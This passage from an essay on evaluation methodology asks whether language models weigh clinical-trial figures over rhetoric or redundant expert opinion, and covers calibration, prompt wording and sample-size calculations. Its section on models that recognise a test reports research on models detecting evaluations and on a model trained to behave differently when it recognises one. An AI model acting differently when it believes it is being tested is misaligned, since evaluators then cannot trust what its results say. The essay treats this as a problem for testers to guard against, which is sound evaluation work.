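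Token probabilities also depend heavily on the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the probability of answers that five open models had already given, placing the same words after different prompts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt reversed whether the token probability or the model's stated confidence was better calibrated. A tester should therefore use the same wording around the answer in all 18 versions.

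Stated probabilities are easier to collect, but models tend to give a few round or extreme values. Log-odds magnify this problem, because going from 95% to 99% adds 1.65, about two thirds of the correct data weight, and 100% is infinite. The tester has to decide before the test how to treat these answers, for example by counting anything above 99% as 99%.

In the experiment closest to this one, *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured how often the probabilities that models state reach the extremes. It gave models a short scene, a statement about it, and one new sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. The models gave the statement's probability before and after the new sentence in separate conversations, so they couldn't adjust the second number to fit the first.

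In all 15 set-ups, the probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of answers that were at most 5% or at least 95% by 6.5 to 39 points. But it usually made the models respond less to the new sentence, by up to 13.7 points. The drug trial has an exact answer, but nobody knows exactly how much a festival should lower the probability of rain, so Jhang couldn't say whether any model moved too far or too little.

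*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes another remedy, which is to average the possible answers using the probabilities the model gave to the digits. If a model writes "75" but gave the first digit a 60% chance of being 7 and a 40% chance of being 8, the weighted average of 75% and 85% is 79%.

Asking "Does it work?" twenty times and counting the answers is the least suitable method here. A model that correctly puts the probability at 77% may say "yes" all twenty times, because "yes" is always the better answer. Asking for the probability twenty times and averaging the replies avoids this problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against making the replies more uniform by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, because this changes the behaviour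 under test and can increase the variation between questions.

Asking the model for the likelihood ratio itself doesn't help. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that direct requests for its logarithm produced exaggerated values, often with the wrong sign.

Some replies will contain no usable number. *From Prompts to Posteriors* recorded these as 50%, which did no harm because they made up fewer than one in a thousand replies. If they were common in the drug test, the same rule would make a model seem less responsive to the data than it is. It is better to ask once more and leave the reply out if it still has no usable number.

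### Order and wording

Carletti and colleagues found that small models gave more weight to whatever came last, so the tester would overestimate the opinion weight if the verdict always followed the table. The table should come last in half of the prompts. Some models may also favour whichever possibility the question names, so half of the prompts should ask for the probability that ostrevane does nothing, which the tester then subtracts from 100%.

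Each version also needs several paraphrases, since a single word, such as "only" in "only 52 recovered", may affect a model's answer. But a paraphrase can change the evidence. Jhang introduced the same sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The second wording reduced the average movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups. If some prompts present the trial's result as a fact and others present it as something a colleague mentioned, there is good reason for the model's answers to differ.

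The drug's name also needs checking. If it resembles the name of a real medicine, that medicine's reputation could influence the model's answer. The tester can check by first asking the model about the name alone. If the prompts have been online long enough to enter a newer model's training text, the tester should replace the names and figures.

### Models that recognise a test

The test needs exact numbers to have a right answer, but they also make it unlike ordinary use. A question with two exact recovery rates and equal starting chances looks like an exercise from a statistics course. A model may apply Bayes' rule because of that resemblance, even if it would never do so when answering a worried patient.

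Models are fairly good at spotting tests in general. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked whether each was a test. Given one of each, the models would correctly pick out the test 76 to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because they asked directly, the researchers treat this as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, which assumes the models answered honestly.

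It is less clear how often recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which recognising a test had little effect on reasoning models, and another in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test.

A tester can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and recalculate the scores without the replies that contain them, as *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) did. For 11 of 15 models, fewer than 5% of replies in any condition contained such remarks, and the remarks didn't explain the main result. The check misses models that recognise a test without writing it down.

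The better safeguard is a second set of prompts in everyday language. In one, a user might paste in a news item about the trial, mention her doctor's opinion of it, and ask whether the drug is likely to help. These prompts have no exact right answer, but the tester can still see whether changing the figures affects the model's answer more than changing the doctor's opinion does.

### How many drugs

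If the test uses only one drug, an odd result may come from the drug's name or a phrase in the prompt. The tester therefore needs to invent many drugs, test each in all 18 versions, and calculate the three scores separately for each drug. Comparing versions of the same drug removes differences between drugs that affect every version equally.

Suppose the tester wants to detect an average rhetoric weight of 0.2, enough to move an answer from 77% to 80%, and the rhetoric weights of individual drugs have a standard deviation of 0.8. The number of drugs needed is

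n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 126

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. With 18 versions per drug, the test needs 2,268 prompts. The standard deviation is a guess, and a pilot with about 30 drugs would provide an estimate to replace it.

Showing that a model passes takes more drugs than showing that it fails. With ten drugs, almost any model would show no statistically significant response to rhetoric. A model's rhetoric weight should be judged close to zero only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. If the true weight is zero, a test with about 170 drugs has an 80% chance of producing such an interval.

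Repeating the same prompts is a poor substitute for testing more drugs. Suppose 0.40 of the 0.64 variance (0.8 squared) comes from real differences between drugs and 0.24 from randomness in the replies. Asking every question three times reduces the variance to 0.40 + 0.24 ÷ 3 = 0.48. The tester could then detect the same effect with 95 drugs instead of 126, but would need 5,130 prompts.

Counting every reply as a separate observation would also make the results look far too precise. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a model's judgements, 8,387 results came from 63 items. Because results for the same item tended to be similar, the full set held about as much information as 870 independent results.

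Few testers could find 170 disputed claims that suit a simple trial. With 20 claims and the same standard deviation, a tester could reliably detect only effects of 0.5 or larger. That is enough to distinguish a data weight of 2.4 from one of 0.8, but not to detect a subtle response to rhetoric.

### What a pass would establish

A model passes if its data weight is close to 2.43 and its other two scores are close to zero, on both the disputed claims and the invented drugs. Its answers then depend on the trial's figures, and a redundant verdict or lively prose has little effect on them. For such questions, that would rule out the strict consensus picture, in which a model only repeats the common view.

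In open-ended conversation, a model has to do several things that the test does for it. The prompt contains the relevant figures, so the model doesn't have to look for them or notice that a seller has left out unfavourable trials. The prompt also defines "works". It states that the specialist has no other information, which a chatbot reading real websites would have to work out for itself. The test also doesn't cover a user who argues for an hour, or one who asks for a treatment plan that assumes the drug works.

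A tester can remove these aids one at a time. If the prompt doesn't say what the specialist has seen, an opinion weight above zero is no longer clearly a mistake, because the specialist might know something that the table doesn't show. A better variation keeps this information but makes it less obvious. Early in a long conversation, the user mentions that her doctor had never heard of ostrevane before reading this trial. Twenty messages later, she pastes in the figures and says what the doctor concluded. If the opinion weight is near zero in the short prompts but 2 in the long conversation, the model discounts a redundant opinion when told it is redundant, but doesn't reliably infer the redundancy from what the user has said.
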